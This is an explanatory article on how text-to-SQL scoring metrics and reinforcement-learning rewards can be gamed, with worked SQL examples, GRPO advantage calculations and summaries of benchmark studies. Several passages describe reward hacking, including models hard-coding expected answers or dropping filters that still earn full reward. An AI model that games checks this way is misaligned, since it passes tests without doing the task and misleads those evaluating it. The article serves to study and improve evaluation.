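# How Text-to-SQL Scores and Rewards Can Be Gamed

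## How a generated SQL query is scored, and what counts as gaming the score

Text-to-SQL lets people who cannot program get answers from a database by asking questions in ordinary language. A language model turns the question into a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases, and the database runs the query and returns a table with the answer. To score a query, a program compares it, or the table it returns, with a human annotator's work. Researchers use these scores to rank systems and to train them through reinforcement learning, which makes an output more or less likely in future depending on its score. The scores only approximate correctness, so some wrong queries score well.

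### Tables, queries and the reference answer

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each column holds one kind of fact, such as a year, and each row holds one record, such as an order. The schema is the list of tables and columns, without the rows. A database instance is one particular set of rows filling those tables. The same schema can have many instances, such as a shop's database today and a year from now.

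Take a shop with a single table called `orders`:

| id | customer | year | status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 2025 | paid |
| 2 | Ben | 2025 | paid |
| 3 | Cal | 2024 | paid |

A user wants to know which customers placed a paid order in 2025. An annotator answers with this query:

```sql
SELECT customer FROM orders WHERE year = 2025 AND status = 'paid'
```

`FROM` names the table, `WHERE` keeps the rows that meet the conditions, and `SELECT` picks the columns to return. The quotation marks mark `'paid'` as a constant (a fixed piece of text), while `status` is a column. The result is a table with one column and two rows, Ana and Ben. The reference query (called the "gold query" in many papers) is the query an annotator wrote as the correct answer to a question.

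The most common score is execution match, or EX. The scoring program runs the generated query *y* and the reference query *y\** on the same instance *D* and compares the results:

$$\mathrm{EX}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{exec}(y, D) = \mathrm{exec}(y^*, D) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A system's execution accuracy is the average of this score over all questions. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) lists it as one of the field's two core metrics, along with matching the query text. To apply the equals sign in the formula, the comparator, which is the code that decides whether two result tables count as the same, needs rules for row order, extra columns and empty results. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that implementations differ on all three.

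Here are four wrong answers to the shop question:

| Name | Query | Result | EX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped filter | `SELECT customer FROM orders WHERE year = 2025` | Ana, Ben | 1 |
| Hard-coded answer | `SELECT 'Ana' AS customer UNION ALL SELECT 'Ben'` | Ana, Ben | 1 |
| Dump | `SELECT * FROM orders` | all three rows, all four columns | 0 |
| Near-copy | `SELECT customer FROM orders WHERE year = 2024 AND status = 'paid'` | Cal | 0 |

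The dropped-filter query doesn't filter for paid orders. It is a lucky match because every order in this instance is paid. If there were also a cancelled 2025 order from a customer called Dee, the query would return Dee as well, while the reference query would not. The hard-coded answer does not read the table (`UNION ALL` puts its two constants in separate rows), so it will return Ana and Ben even if the data changes. The asterisk in the dump means "every column", so the query returns the two correct names along with ten unneeded cells. The near-copy differs from the reference query by one character and returns the one customer who should be excluded.

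EX catches the dump and the near-copy, but other scores reward them. The near-copy shares eleven of its twelve space-separated pieces with the reference query, so a score that compares text gives it close to full marks. The dump contains both expected names, which is enough to do well on a score that counts how much of the right answer appears anywhere in the result. Changing the score to block one wrong query can let another through.

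People still use those other scores because EX is all or nothing. *Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a query that links its tables perfectly but filters on `'Female'` where the database stores `'F'`. That query scores 0, the same as one that is completely made up.

### Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0

Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks, meaning public sets of questions with databases and reference queries.

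Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Spider*, collected 10,181 questions over 200 databases in 138 subject areas, all written and reviewed by eleven computer science students. The main setting tests systems on databases that were not in their training data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues warned that a wrong query can return the same result as the reference query, for instance when both return only a missing value.

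*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, a larger and messier benchmark that pairs 12,751 questions with queries over 95 databases totalling 33.4 gigabytes and supplies hints about what odd values and codes mean. Two annotators independently wrote a query for each question, and experts intervened when the results differed, so the reference queries were themselves checked partly by execution match.

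*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has 632 tasks on business databases that often have more than a thousand columns. Its scoring scripts ignore columns the question did not require. The maintainers later found that many tasks have several valid queries that return different correct results, and according to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) they have kept updating the scoring since.

Systems now score high enough on these benchmarks for small scoring mistakes to matter. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* gives 82% as the top score on the BIRD leaderboard, with the strongest general-purpose models in the mid-80s and human annotators at 92.96%. Spider 2.0-Snow, the version hosted entirely on the Snowflake data platform, has 547 questions, and the top score on the leaderboard at XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* site is 90.31. Two lower-ranked systems scored 82.81 and 82.63, a difference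 of one question, so a single lucky match can decide which ranks higher.

### The same number as a training reward

A leaderboard score describes a finished system, but in reinforcement learning the score is the reward, so it shapes the system during training. The usual reward for text-to-SQL is EX itself, which is 1 if the generated query returns the reference result on the benchmark database. Thinking Machines notes that this rule "mirrors the scoring used in evaluation". Dave and colleagues trace this style of training to 2025 and find that many of the strongest systems on public leaderboards use it. Nair and colleagues describe other rewards that some developers use, including composites that add points for matching pieces of text or naming the right tables, and rewards that compare the structure of the generated and reference queries without running either.

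Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced the training algorithm that most of this work uses, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model produces a group of *G* complete attempts, or rollouts, at the same question. Each rollout *i* gets a reward *r*<sub>i</sub>, and its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

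that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one. The text-to-SQL systems *Progress-SQL* (2026) and *HarnessSQL* (2026) both use this formula (the latter adds a tiny constant below the line to avoid dividing by zero).

Suppose a model answers the shop question five times, producing the correct query and each of the four wrong ones once. Under EX the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. A perfect judge would give 1 only to the correct query, for a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

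| Rollout | EX reward | Advantage under EX | Advantage under a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct query | 1 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Dropped filter | 1 | +0.82 | −0.50 |
| Hard-coded answer | 1 | +0.82 | −0.50 |
| Dump | 0 | −1.22 | −0.50 |
| Near-copy | 0 | −1.22 | −0.50 |

Two wrong queries now get the same reinforcement as the right one, which gets less than half of what it should have.

Advantages are calculated relative to the group, so if every rollout in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *HarnessSQL* therefore counts a question as effective only if some of its rollouts succeed and some fail. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages on questions where nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed. If only one rollout in eight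 succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, even if it succeeded by hard-coding the answer to a question the model cannot otherwise solve.

A wrong query that earns full reward will not necessarily become more common during training. The query with the dropped filter has the same advantage as the correct query, so the reward favours neither. Nair and colleagues prove more generally that if queries with a certain error earn the same average reward as queries without it, the expected update does not specifically push the model toward or away from that error. They also ran a simulation that tracks two error rates and involves no actual language model. After 2,000 training steps, table-joining errors that never changed the output were still at their starting rate of 20%, while errors in filter conditions, which usually did change the output, had fallen to 0.4%. By default, then, training should fail to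 remove a lucky match. The match will become more common only if something else favours it, such as being easier for the model to produce than the correct query.

### Scoring errors, shortcuts, luck and reward hacking

"Gaming the score" is a loose phrase, and people apply it to at least four different things.

A scoring error is a wrong verdict on one query. The EX of 1 for the dropped filter is a scoring error, and so is a 0 for a correct query. Correct queries often get a 0 because reference queries and questions contain mistakes. Jin, Choi and colleagues found annotation errors in 52.8% of the BIRD items they examined and 66.1% of those from Spider 2.0-Snow. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, audited Spider, BIRD and a smaller benchmark and traced over two-thirds of the apparent model failures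 to flawed labels. Those flawed labels lowered the systems' scores, and no gaming was involved.

A shortcut is any way to score well without answering the question correctly. Whether a shortcut exists depends on how queries are scored. If they are scored on a single fixed database instance, writing `'Ana'` and `'Ben'` as constants is a shortcut even if no model ever does it. Researchers can therefore look for shortcuts without training a model. Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026) did this in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* by generating hard-coded answers with a program and scoring them before their training runs. Every hard-coded answer received full marks when scored by a match on one database.

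A query can also match the reference result by luck when it is a real attempt to compute the answer but contains an ordinary mistake. Rai and colleagues read 48 wrong attempts by their trained models, 18 of which had matched the reference result by luck. They found mistakes such as using order dates in place of payment dates and adding unnecessary status filters, but no hard-coded answers. Forty-eight attempts by one small model on synthetic shop data are limited evidence, but they are a reason to be cautious about treating a high rate of lucky matches as a sign of gaming.

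Researchers define reward hacking in more than one way. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines it as optimising a proxy reward (here EX) in a way that leads to poor results on the true reward (here actual correctness). The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. It shows that, across all possible randomised policies, two reward functions that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. EX does not meet it. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and gets the rest wrong in ways EX detects. After training, it answers 50 correctly and hard-codes the expected results for another 30. EX has risen from 60 to 80, while true accuracy has fallen from 60 to 50.

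*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses that drop to define reward hacking. A policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. This can be measured, but it fits text-to-SQL awkwardly. If the trained model in the example instead answered 65 questions correctly and hard-coded 15, its true accuracy would have gone up. By this test there would be no hacking, even though the model learned to hard-code and the score overstates its accuracy by 15 points. For a study of scores, it is more useful to define reward hacking by the behaviour and its cause, as a model's use of a shortcut that it learned because training rewarded it. That is close to the wording in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), where an agent exploits "flaws, ambiguities, or unintended shortcuts" in its reward function.

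Of the four, only reward hacking requires optimisation pressure. Scoring errors and lucky matches occur even in a model that was never exposed to the score, and a shortcut can exist for years without being used. None of the four requires intent. The GRPO formula uses only rewards, so a hard-coded answer gets +0.82 whether the model reasoned its way to the trick or found it by chance while sampling. Similarly, a model may first drop a status filter by mistake, but if it comes to drop such filters more often because doing so kept earning full reward, that is also reward hacking.

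This makes reward hacking difficult to establish from a query alone. A hard-coded answer in a log proves only that the model wrote one. Showing that training caused it requires evidence that hard-coded answers become more common during training and, preferably, that they stay rare in a second run that is identical except that its reward gives them no credit.

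## Scoring by the text or structure of the query

The simplest way to score a generated query is to compare it with the reference query without running either. In 2020 the official score on Spider worked this way, and some developers still use such comparisons as training rewards. Since no database is involved, a wrong query can't pass by happening to return the right result on a particular set of rows. However, a correct query can be marked wrong, because SQL has many ways to express the same request and the annotator wrote down only one of them.

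### Exact string match and n-gram overlap

Exact string match gives 1 if the predicted query has the same text as the reference query and 0 otherwise. It never accepts a wrong query unless the reference is wrong, but it rejects nearly every correct alternative. Dave and colleagues point out that listing the same conditions in a different order is enough to cause a mismatch.

Overlap scores are more forgiving. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive pieces of text, so with *n* = 2 (a bigram) the reference query for the shop begins `SELECT customer`, `customer FROM`, `FROM orders`. Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, use bigram overlap as one term of a combined reward. It is the number of bigrams the two queries share, divided by the number that occur in either:

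$$J(y, y^*) = \frac{|B(y) \cap B(y^*)|}{|B(y) \cup B(y^*)|}$$

where *B* is the set of a query's bigrams. The shop's reference query has eleven. The near-copy, which asks for 2024 instead of 2025, changes the two that contain the year. The queries therefore share 9 of 13 distinct bigrams, for a score of 0.69.

Here are two correct answers to the same question. The first swaps the conditions, and the second gives the table an alias (a short name, here `o`), as many programmers do by habit:

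```sql
SELECT customer FROM orders WHERE status = 'paid' AND year = 2025

SELECT o.customer FROM orders AS o WHERE o.status = 'paid' AND o.year = 2025
```

The last column of the next table shows the advantage each query would get if these five formed one GRPO group and bigram overlap were the only reward.

| Query | Correct? | Shared bigrams | Overlap | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | no | 9 of 13 | 0.69 | +1.01 |
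| Dropped filter | no | 7 of 11 | 0.64 | +0.81 |
| Conditions swapped | yes | 8 of 14 | 0.57 | +0.58 |
| Table alias | yes | 3 of 21 | 0.14 | −0.94 |
| Hard-coded answer | no | 0 of 18 | 0.00 | −1.45 |

The near-copy scores higher than both correct queries. Training on this group would make the correct query with the alias less likely. But the hard-coded answer scores lowest, whereas EX gives it full marks.

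Mistakes in joins lower the score even less. A join links the rows of two tables, and its condition states which columns have to match. A wrong condition can ruin the entire result even if it differs from the correct one by a single piece of text. If a query has *n* distinct bigrams and one piece in the middle changes, the overlap is usually (*n* − 2)/(*n* + 2). That is 0.69 for the shop query's eleven bigrams and 0.90 for a query with forty. Queries with joins tend to be long, so the penalty for a wrong condition tends to be small.

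Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024), in *ETM*, give a good example, shown here with different aliases:

```sql
SELECT * FROM dogs AS d JOIN breeds AS b ON d.breed_code = b.breed_code

SELECT * FROM dogs AS d JOIN breeds AS b ON d.breed_code = b.breed_name
```

The second query compares a breed's code with its name, which is nonsense. The error is in the last piece of text, so only one bigram changes and the overlap is 12/14, or 0.86. A correct version that leaves out the aliases and writes `dogs.breed_code = breeds.breed_code` scores 4/18, or 0.22.

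### Spider's exact set match

Yu and colleagues wanted a score that would not penalize a query for listing its conditions in a different order. *SyntaxSQLNet* (2018) describes their script, which splits each query into clauses (`SELECT`, `WHERE`, `GROUP BY`, `ORDER BY` and others) and compares them one at a time. Exact set match is 1 if every clause matches. The script treats the parts of a clause as a set, so `year = 2025 AND status = 'paid'` matches `status = 'paid' AND year = 2025`.

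The script also skips a good deal. Some of this was deliberate. The best system at Spider's release got 12.4%, and Yu and colleagues thought it more realistic at that stage to test whether a model could find the right structure and columns than whether it could fill in constants. Other omissions were bugs. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, and later Ascoli and colleagues documented these:

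| What the script skips | A wrong query that passes |
|---|---|
| Constants | The near-copy, with 2024 for 2025 |
| Join conditions | Dogs joined to breeds by name instead of code |
| Which table a column belongs to | A name from the course schedule instead of the teacher table |
| `DISTINCT` (remove repeats), except inside functions such as `COUNT` | A list of dog names with repeats |
| The number after `LIMIT` (how many rows to return) | The two latest dates instead of the latest one |

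The near-copy therefore gets full marks on a score that people usually describe as strict. Researchers can turn on a check for constants, but Ascoli and colleagues found that published Spider results still left it off, and that the number after `LIMIT` goes unchecked even when that check is on.

Exact set match also marks correct queries wrong. Zhong and colleagues list pairs it treats as different, including `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(state)`, `MAX` and a descending sort with `LIMIT 1`, and `EXCEPT` and `NOT IN`. Queries that join an unneeded table are another common case. Several of these pairs are equivalent only under certain conditions. Ascoli and colleagues note that `COUNT(state)` equals `COUNT(*)` only if no state is missing, and that replacing `EXCEPT` with `NOT IN` is safe only if the column has no repeats or missing values. A scoring program can find such guarantees in the schema, but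 not in the text of the two queries.

Zhong and colleagues measured these errors in 21 systems submitted to Spider by comparing exact set match with the results of running each query on many database instances. After they repaired the join bug, exact set match wrongly rejected 2.6% of queries on average, and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. It wrongly accepted 0.5% on average. Without the repair, its ranking of the systems agreed with the many-database ranking at only 0.40, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The repair alone raised this to 0.91.

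Those systems date from 2020 or earlier. Ascoli and colleagues repeated the exercise with nine later systems built on language models, with the checks for constants and `DISTINCT` switched on. On Spider, false negative rates ranged from 3.2% to 17.5% and false positive rates from 2.8% to 6.1%. On BIRD, false negative rates ranged from 20.7% to 28.9%, largely because the script could not parse the more complex queries. No system scored above 9.1% on BIRD under exact set match, but the highest execution accuracy was 52.1%.

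By then, both leaderboards used execution for their main ranking. Dave and colleagues still count exact match among the standard metrics, but warn that no metric works well on its own.

### Matching syntax trees

A parser can turn a query into an abstract syntax tree, in which each clause is a branch and each column or constant is a leaf. Comparing trees removes trivial differences such as spacing. *Exploring the Landscape of Text-to-SQL with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such score, TSED, which is based on the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. For the near-copy, the only edit is one changed leaf.

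Ascoli and colleagues' own score, Enhanced Tree Matching (ETM), rewrites both trees into a standard form before comparing them. Nine preliminary rules handle differences such as capitalization, aliases and the order of conditions. Another 26 cover deeper equivalences, many of which apply only if the schema guarantees them. For example, ETM treats `SELECT DISTINCT name` and `SELECT name` as equal only if the schema says that names are unique. ETM also checks join conditions. The score is still all or nothing, so a query with a wrong join gets zero.

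Across the nine systems, ETM's highest false positive rate was 0.3% and its highest false negative rate was 2.7%. These rates are probably lower than they would be on other systems, because Ascoli and colleagues wrote the rules after reading the mismatches of the systems they then tested. A different model could write a correct query in a form that no rule covers, and ETM would give it 0.

Without such rules, tree matching is not much better than counting words. *FuncEvalGMN* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well different scores separate correct queries from wrong ones. It used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct query scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On queries written by language models, an n-gram score called CrystalBLEU reached 0.65 and a rule that matches syntax trees reached 0.69. On a second set, made by rewriting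 queries into equivalent forms, they fell to 0.53 and 0.57. Even a neural network trained to compare syntax trees fell from 0.91 to 0.58. It had done well on the first set because the correct queries there mostly looked like their references.

### Paying a model to write like the annotators

When these scores are used as rewards, a model gains by reusing the annotators' table and column names, aliases and favourite constructions, even in a query that is wrong. It also loses reward whenever it writes a correct query in a different form. The annotators' habits are especially easy to learn on Spider, because Yu and colleagues made the training data consistent by telling all annotators to choose the same query pattern whenever several were equivalent.

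Exact set match can greatly widen the gap between models. In Ascoli and colleagues' tests, CodeS, a model fine-tuned on Spider's training queries, had an execution accuracy of 83.5%. C3, which prompts ChatGPT without showing it any of those queries, had 79.8%. The gap grew from 3.7 points to 32.5 under exact set match and 16.8 under ETM. Some of the gap under ETM is real, because C3 also had the most lucky matches of the systems tested on Spider.

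*Fine-tuning text-to-SQL models with reinforcement-learning training objectives* (Nguyen, Phan and Piccardi, 2025) uses a score of this kind as a reward. It compares five parts of the query (`SELECT`, `WHERE`, `GROUP BY`, `ORDER BY`, and the operators that combine two results) and gives a fifth of a point for each match. A part that is absent from both queries counts as a match. In the paper's example, a query with an entirely wrong `WHERE` clause scores 4/5. By the same rule, the dump from the shop database scores 3/5 without getting any clause right. Joins are not among the five parts, so a wrong join condition does not lower the reward.

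Training a 60-million-parameter model with this reward raised exact set match on Spider from 45.8% to 52.4%, and execution accuracy from 46.2% to 50.8%. Nguyen and colleagues think exact set match gained more because the reward resembles it. The model got better at answering questions, but its exact set match score came to overstate the improvement. After training, exact set match was higher than execution accuracy, so at least 1.6% of the generated queries passed the supposedly stricter test but returned the wrong result. The gap was only 0.1 points when the reward had little weight in training, and it mostly widened as the weight rose. This is at most a hint, because the gap amounts to about 17 questions and a second training algorithm produced no such gap.

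GPT-4, which was not trained on Spider's style in this comparison, scored 44.2% on exact set match and 54.5% on execution. The tiny model scored higher than GPT-4 on exact set match but lower on execution.

### Graph-Reward-SQL

The best case for a reward that runs no queries comes from Weng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Reward-SQL*. It builds on Zhan and colleagues' work and scores a finished query in four steps:

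1. A tool called Apache Calcite converts both queries into trees of operations, such as "filter these rows" or "join these tables". It also reorders operations and removes redundant ones, so many different spellings end up as the same tree.
2. Extra links between the operations record their order and the path of each column through the query. This turns each tree into a graph.
3. A small neural network, trained on pairs of queries labelled as equivalent or not, processes the two graphs together and turns each into a list of numbers.
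4. The reward is 1 minus the distance between the two lists, with a floor of 0. A query with a syntax error gets −1, and one that Calcite cannot convert gets −0.6.

A second reward grades work in progress. It applies when the model writes its query as a series of named subqueries. After each one, a program counts how much of the reference query's tree the model has matched so far:

$$R_i = \frac{\text{reference nodes matched by subqueries } 1 \text{ to } i}{\text{all reference nodes}}$$

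A node is one element of the tree. This fraction counts only reference nodes, so it doesn't penalize additions. For example, a subquery that selects the paid orders of 2025 but adds `customer = 'Ana'` would still cover every reference node. The score for the finished query has to penalize the extra condition.

Weng and colleagues trained models on Spider with different rewards. Their version of EX also penalized wrong results and errors. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training. For Spider, they ran each query on many database instances. For BIRD, they used only the original instance and left out the benchmark's hints.

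| Reward | 1.3B model, Spider | 1.3B model, BIRD | 7B model, Spider | 7B model, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 57.7 | 13.3 | 62.7 | 22.7 |
| Syntax-tree matching | 60.0 | 12.5 | – | – |
| EX | 65.3 | 17.2 | 76.4 | 28.5 |
| Graph matching | 67.7 | 16.1 | 78.5 | 29.9 |

Graph matching does slightly better than EX on Spider, but the differences between the two methods are only a point or two, with one reported figure per setting, so it is safer to call them about equally good. Graph matching is also much faster, taking 0.023 seconds per query against 1.088 for EX.

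The stepwise reward seems to contribute less than the headline gains. The 1.3B model scored 5.9 points higher on BIRD with it than with graph matching alone, but 4.3 of those points came from adding rewritten queries from BIRD's own training set to the warm-up training.

The network has no access to the database's rows, but whether two queries are equivalent can depend on them. In one of Weng and colleagues' examples, the model's query selects male superheroes with `gender_id = 1`, while the reference query uses `gender = 'Male'`. Whether these agree depends on what the gender table lists under 1. A query that runs in the real database would also get −0.6 if Calcite could not convert it.

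The reward is also a trained model, and it misjudges some queries. Training with its first version worked less well than training with EX. Weng and colleagues examined cases where its score disagreed with the execution result, identified several types of error, and added 3,397 training pairs to fix them. The largest group, 1,094 pairs, taught the network that swapping comparison operators, such as `>` for `>=`, changes a query's meaning. They needed execution results to find these errors, and a model under training could find others. There is no sign that theirs did, since the graph score separated correct from incorrect results with an AUC above 0.976 throughout training. They acknowledge that the network judges queries in Spider's style more accurately than the more complex ones in BIRD, and think this is why their smaller models did slightly worse on BIRD than those trained with EX.

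### Do the advantages hold up?

Defenders of text-based scores say that they take little compute, need no database and give a dense signal, meaning that they give wrong answers partial credit instead of scoring them all 0. The first two points are true. Scoring without a database also gives real protection against hard-coded answers, but less against dropped filters, since a query with a dropped filter still scored 0.64 in the bigram example.

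Density is the weakest of the three. A dense score gives GRPO something to learn from when every query in a group is wrong, but it is useful only if it usually ranks better queries higher. On rewritten queries, n-gram and syntax-tree scores do this barely better than chance. The training results are consistent with this. Syntax-tree matching improved the 1.3B model by 2.2 points on Spider but made it 0.8 points worse on BIRD, while EX improved it by 7.5 and 3.9 points. In *Reasoning-SQL*, adding the bigram term raised bigram overlap by 3.9 points but execution accuracy by only 0.65.

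The defence works better for structural scores that first remove differences of style, and best when those scores supplement EX. Weng and colleagues also tried pairs of rewards on the 1.3B model. With EX as the only reward, the model averaged 41.3% over the two benchmarks. Adding a reward that counts matching nodes in Calcite's simplified trees raised this to 43.5%, the best of any pair they tried. Adding a similar reward based on raw syntax trees to EX lowered the average to 39.4%.

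## How two result tables are compared

Running both queries removes the problem of style, but the scoring program still has to decide when two result tables count as the same. Suppose the shop's `orders` table now lists a price and a delivery fee, and Ana has ordered twice:

| id | customer | year | price | fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 2025 | 30 | 4 |
| 2 | Ben | 2025 | 50 | 5 |
| 3 | Ana | 2025 | 50 | 4 |
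| 4 | Cal | 2024 | 20 | 3 |

One query for the customers who ordered in 2025 returns Ana, Ben and Ana, while another returns Ana and Ben. These are the same answer if the user wants to know who ordered, but not if the user wants one name per order. A comparator needs a rule for duplicate rows and for at least six other differences. A lenient rule lets some wrong queries pass, and a strict one fails some correct queries.

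In each pair below, the reference query comes first and the generated query second. The three dots stand for `FROM orders WHERE year = 2025`.

| Difference | Wrong query that a lenient rule accepts | Good query that a strict rule rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rows | List the price of every order: `SELECT price …` / `SELECT DISTINCT price …` | Who ordered? `SELECT customer …` / `SELECT DISTINCT customer …` |
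| Row order | List the orders, dearest first: `SELECT id … ORDER BY price DESC` / `SELECT id …` | Who ordered? `SELECT customer …` / `SELECT customer … ORDER BY customer` |
| Column order | Show each order's price and fee: `SELECT id, price, fee …` / `SELECT id, fee AS price, price AS fee …` | Show customers and prices: `SELECT customer, price …` / `SELECT price, customer …` |
| Extra columns | What did the goods cost in total? `SELECT SUM(price) …` / `SELECT SUM(price), SUM(price + fee) …` | Who placed each order? `SELECT customer …` / `SELECT id, customer …` |
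| Rounding | What are fees as a share of prices? `SELECT 1.0 * SUM(fee) / SUM(price) …` / `SELECT 1.0 * SUM(fee) / SUM(price + fee) …` | What was the average price? `SELECT AVG(price) …` / `SELECT ROUND(AVG(price), 2) …` |
| Empty results | Who ordered in 2026? `SELECT customer FROM orders WHERE year = 2026` / `SELECT 1 WHERE FALSE` | Who ordered in 2026? `SELECT customer FROM orders WHERE year = 2026` / the same query |
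| Ties | Which orders had the highest price? `SELECT id … AND price = (SELECT MAX(price) …)` / `SELECT id … ORDER BY price DESC LIMIT 1` | Name an order with the highest price: `SELECT id … ORDER BY price DESC LIMIT 1` / `SELECT id … ORDER BY price DESC, id DESC LIMIT 1` |

The lenient rounding rule here allows a difference of 0.01, so 0.100 and 0.091 match. The strict rule for empty results marks every empty result wrong, even when it is correct. When rows tie, the lenient rule accepts any one of them, while the strict rule accepts only the row the reference query happened to return.

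*Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas, 2025) argues that every such relaxation implicitly resolves an ambiguity in the question. The paper lists six plausible queries for "What ages do people have?", which differ in how they handle repeats and missing ages and in whether they add a count. A benchmark usually stores only one of them, so developers loosen the comparator to accept more interpretations. The looser rule then applies to every question, so a comparator that ignores repeats treats `SELECT` and `SELECT DISTINCT` as equally good even when the user asked for each name once. A strict rule also resolves the ambiguity, by accepting only the annotator's interpretation.

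### Repeated rows and the missing DISTINCT

There are three common ways to compare rows:

- Set comparison requires the same rows to appear in both results, no matter how often.
- Multiset comparison also requires each row to appear the same number of times.
- List comparison requires the same row at every position.

BIRD compares results as sets. The scoring code in the public *MAG SQL* repository shows the usual pattern, which tests whether `set(predicted_res) == set(ground_truth_res)`. Converting a result to a set discards duplicate rows and row order. Column order still counts because each row keeps its cells in sequence, although it should not, according to a comment in the code. Renggli and colleagues instead describe BIRD's rule as a comparison of loose cell values that also ignores column order. They complain that benchmarks often leave such rules undocumented, so researchers have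 to work them out from the code.

Under set comparison, a query that uses `SELECT customer` where it needed `SELECT DISTINCT customer` gets the same reward as the correct query, so training gives the model no reason to learn when duplicate rows matter. Testing on more database instances might reveal a wrong query that matches by chance, but it can't reveal this error, because set comparison always ignores duplicate rows.

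The blind spot affects only the final output. On the shop's 2025 orders, `COUNT(customer)` returns 3 and `COUNT(DISTINCT customer)` returns 2, which any comparator can tell apart. Models can still get such counts wrong if they are trained on reference queries that do. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026) corrected about 2,500 questions from BIRD's training set. One of the original reference queries counted users after a join that repeated each user once per tweet. A model they trained on uncorrected data used `DISTINCT` correctly in only 5 of 30 problems that required it.

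Comparing the tables as multisets would expose the missing `DISTINCT`, but it would also make the score depend on annotators' habits in using it. Renggli and colleagues found 151 queries in Spider's test set (7%) that remove duplicates from the final output, and very few of the corresponding questions ask for unique results. Even within one bakery database, the reference query for customers who bought apple tarts uses `DISTINCT`, while the one for customers who shopped more than ten times does not.

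### Robust execution match

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *DualSQL*, designed a comparator called robust execution match (REX) that counts repeats but forgives column order. Some comparators for Spider already forgave it. Zhong and colleagues treated two results as equal if they differed only in the order of their columns. REX works as follows:

1. If the reference query contains `ORDER BY`, rows have to match position by position. Otherwise they can come in any order.
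2. Columns with the same name in both results form pairs. REX matches the remaining columns by content, looking for the pairing that makes the two tables most alike.
3. If row order is free, REX also has to work out which rows correspond. For tables of up to four columns it searches for the best alignment, and if no column names match, it tries every column order (at most 24). For wider tables it first lines up the rows by the one or two columns with the most distinct values, then compares position by position.
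4. REX computes a score and accepts the query only if the score is exactly 1:

$$\text{score} = s \cdot \frac{C^*}{\max(C^*, C)} \cdot \frac{N^*}{\max(N^*, N)}$$

Here *s* is the similarity of the matched cells, from 0 to 1. *C\** and *N\** are the numbers of columns and rows in the reference result, and *C* and *N* are the same counts for the generated result. If the reference returns Ana and Ben and the generated query returns Ana, Ben and Ana, the last factor is 2/3 and the query fails. A single extra column also makes the query fail.

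Chen and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model once with each comparator as the reward for correctness and tested both versions on BIRD:

| Comparator in the reward | Score under EX | Score under REX |
|---|---|---|
| EX | 69.2 | 63.7 |
| REX | 69.6 | 66.7 |

The gain of 0.4 points under EX is small enough to be noise. The gain of 3.0 points under REX is more convincing, though a model trained on REX has an advantage when REX is the test. Chen and colleagues also looked at the errors and found that the model trained with EX struggled with questions that require `DISTINCT` or `ORDER BY`, where set comparison gives no signal.

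Another of their experiments suggests that models avoid many of these errors by looking at the results of their queries. Removing the tool that lets the finished system run queries lowered its score by 2.5 points under EX and 6.8 under REX.

REX is looser than EX about columns, although Chen and colleagues call it stricter. The choice of metric can change which model ranks higher. On Spider, the team's 8-billion-parameter system scored higher than its 4-billion-parameter one under EX (83.1 to 81.9) but lower under REX (80.8 to 85.3). Tolerance of column order could explain why the smaller system's score rose under REX, but not why the larger system's score fell.

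REX also relies on the reference query to determine what the question requires. If an annotator sorted the rows out of habit, a correct query that leaves them unsorted gets 0. For wide tables, the shortcut in step 3 could pair the wrong rows when several share the same values in the chosen columns. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REX is still a proxy and can give false signals.

### Ties, "any two" and ranked lists

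Some questions have several correct results on the same database. If a user asks for any two papers by an author who has written ten, there are 45 correct pairs, but an ordinary comparator accepts only the pair that the reference query returned.

Zhu and colleagues use subset-based grading for these questions. They remove the limit from the reference query so that it returns all ten papers, then check that the generated result is a subset of those and has the right size. Without the size check, an empty result would pass, because it is a subset of any result. The check should also count distinct papers, or a query could pass by returning one paper twice.

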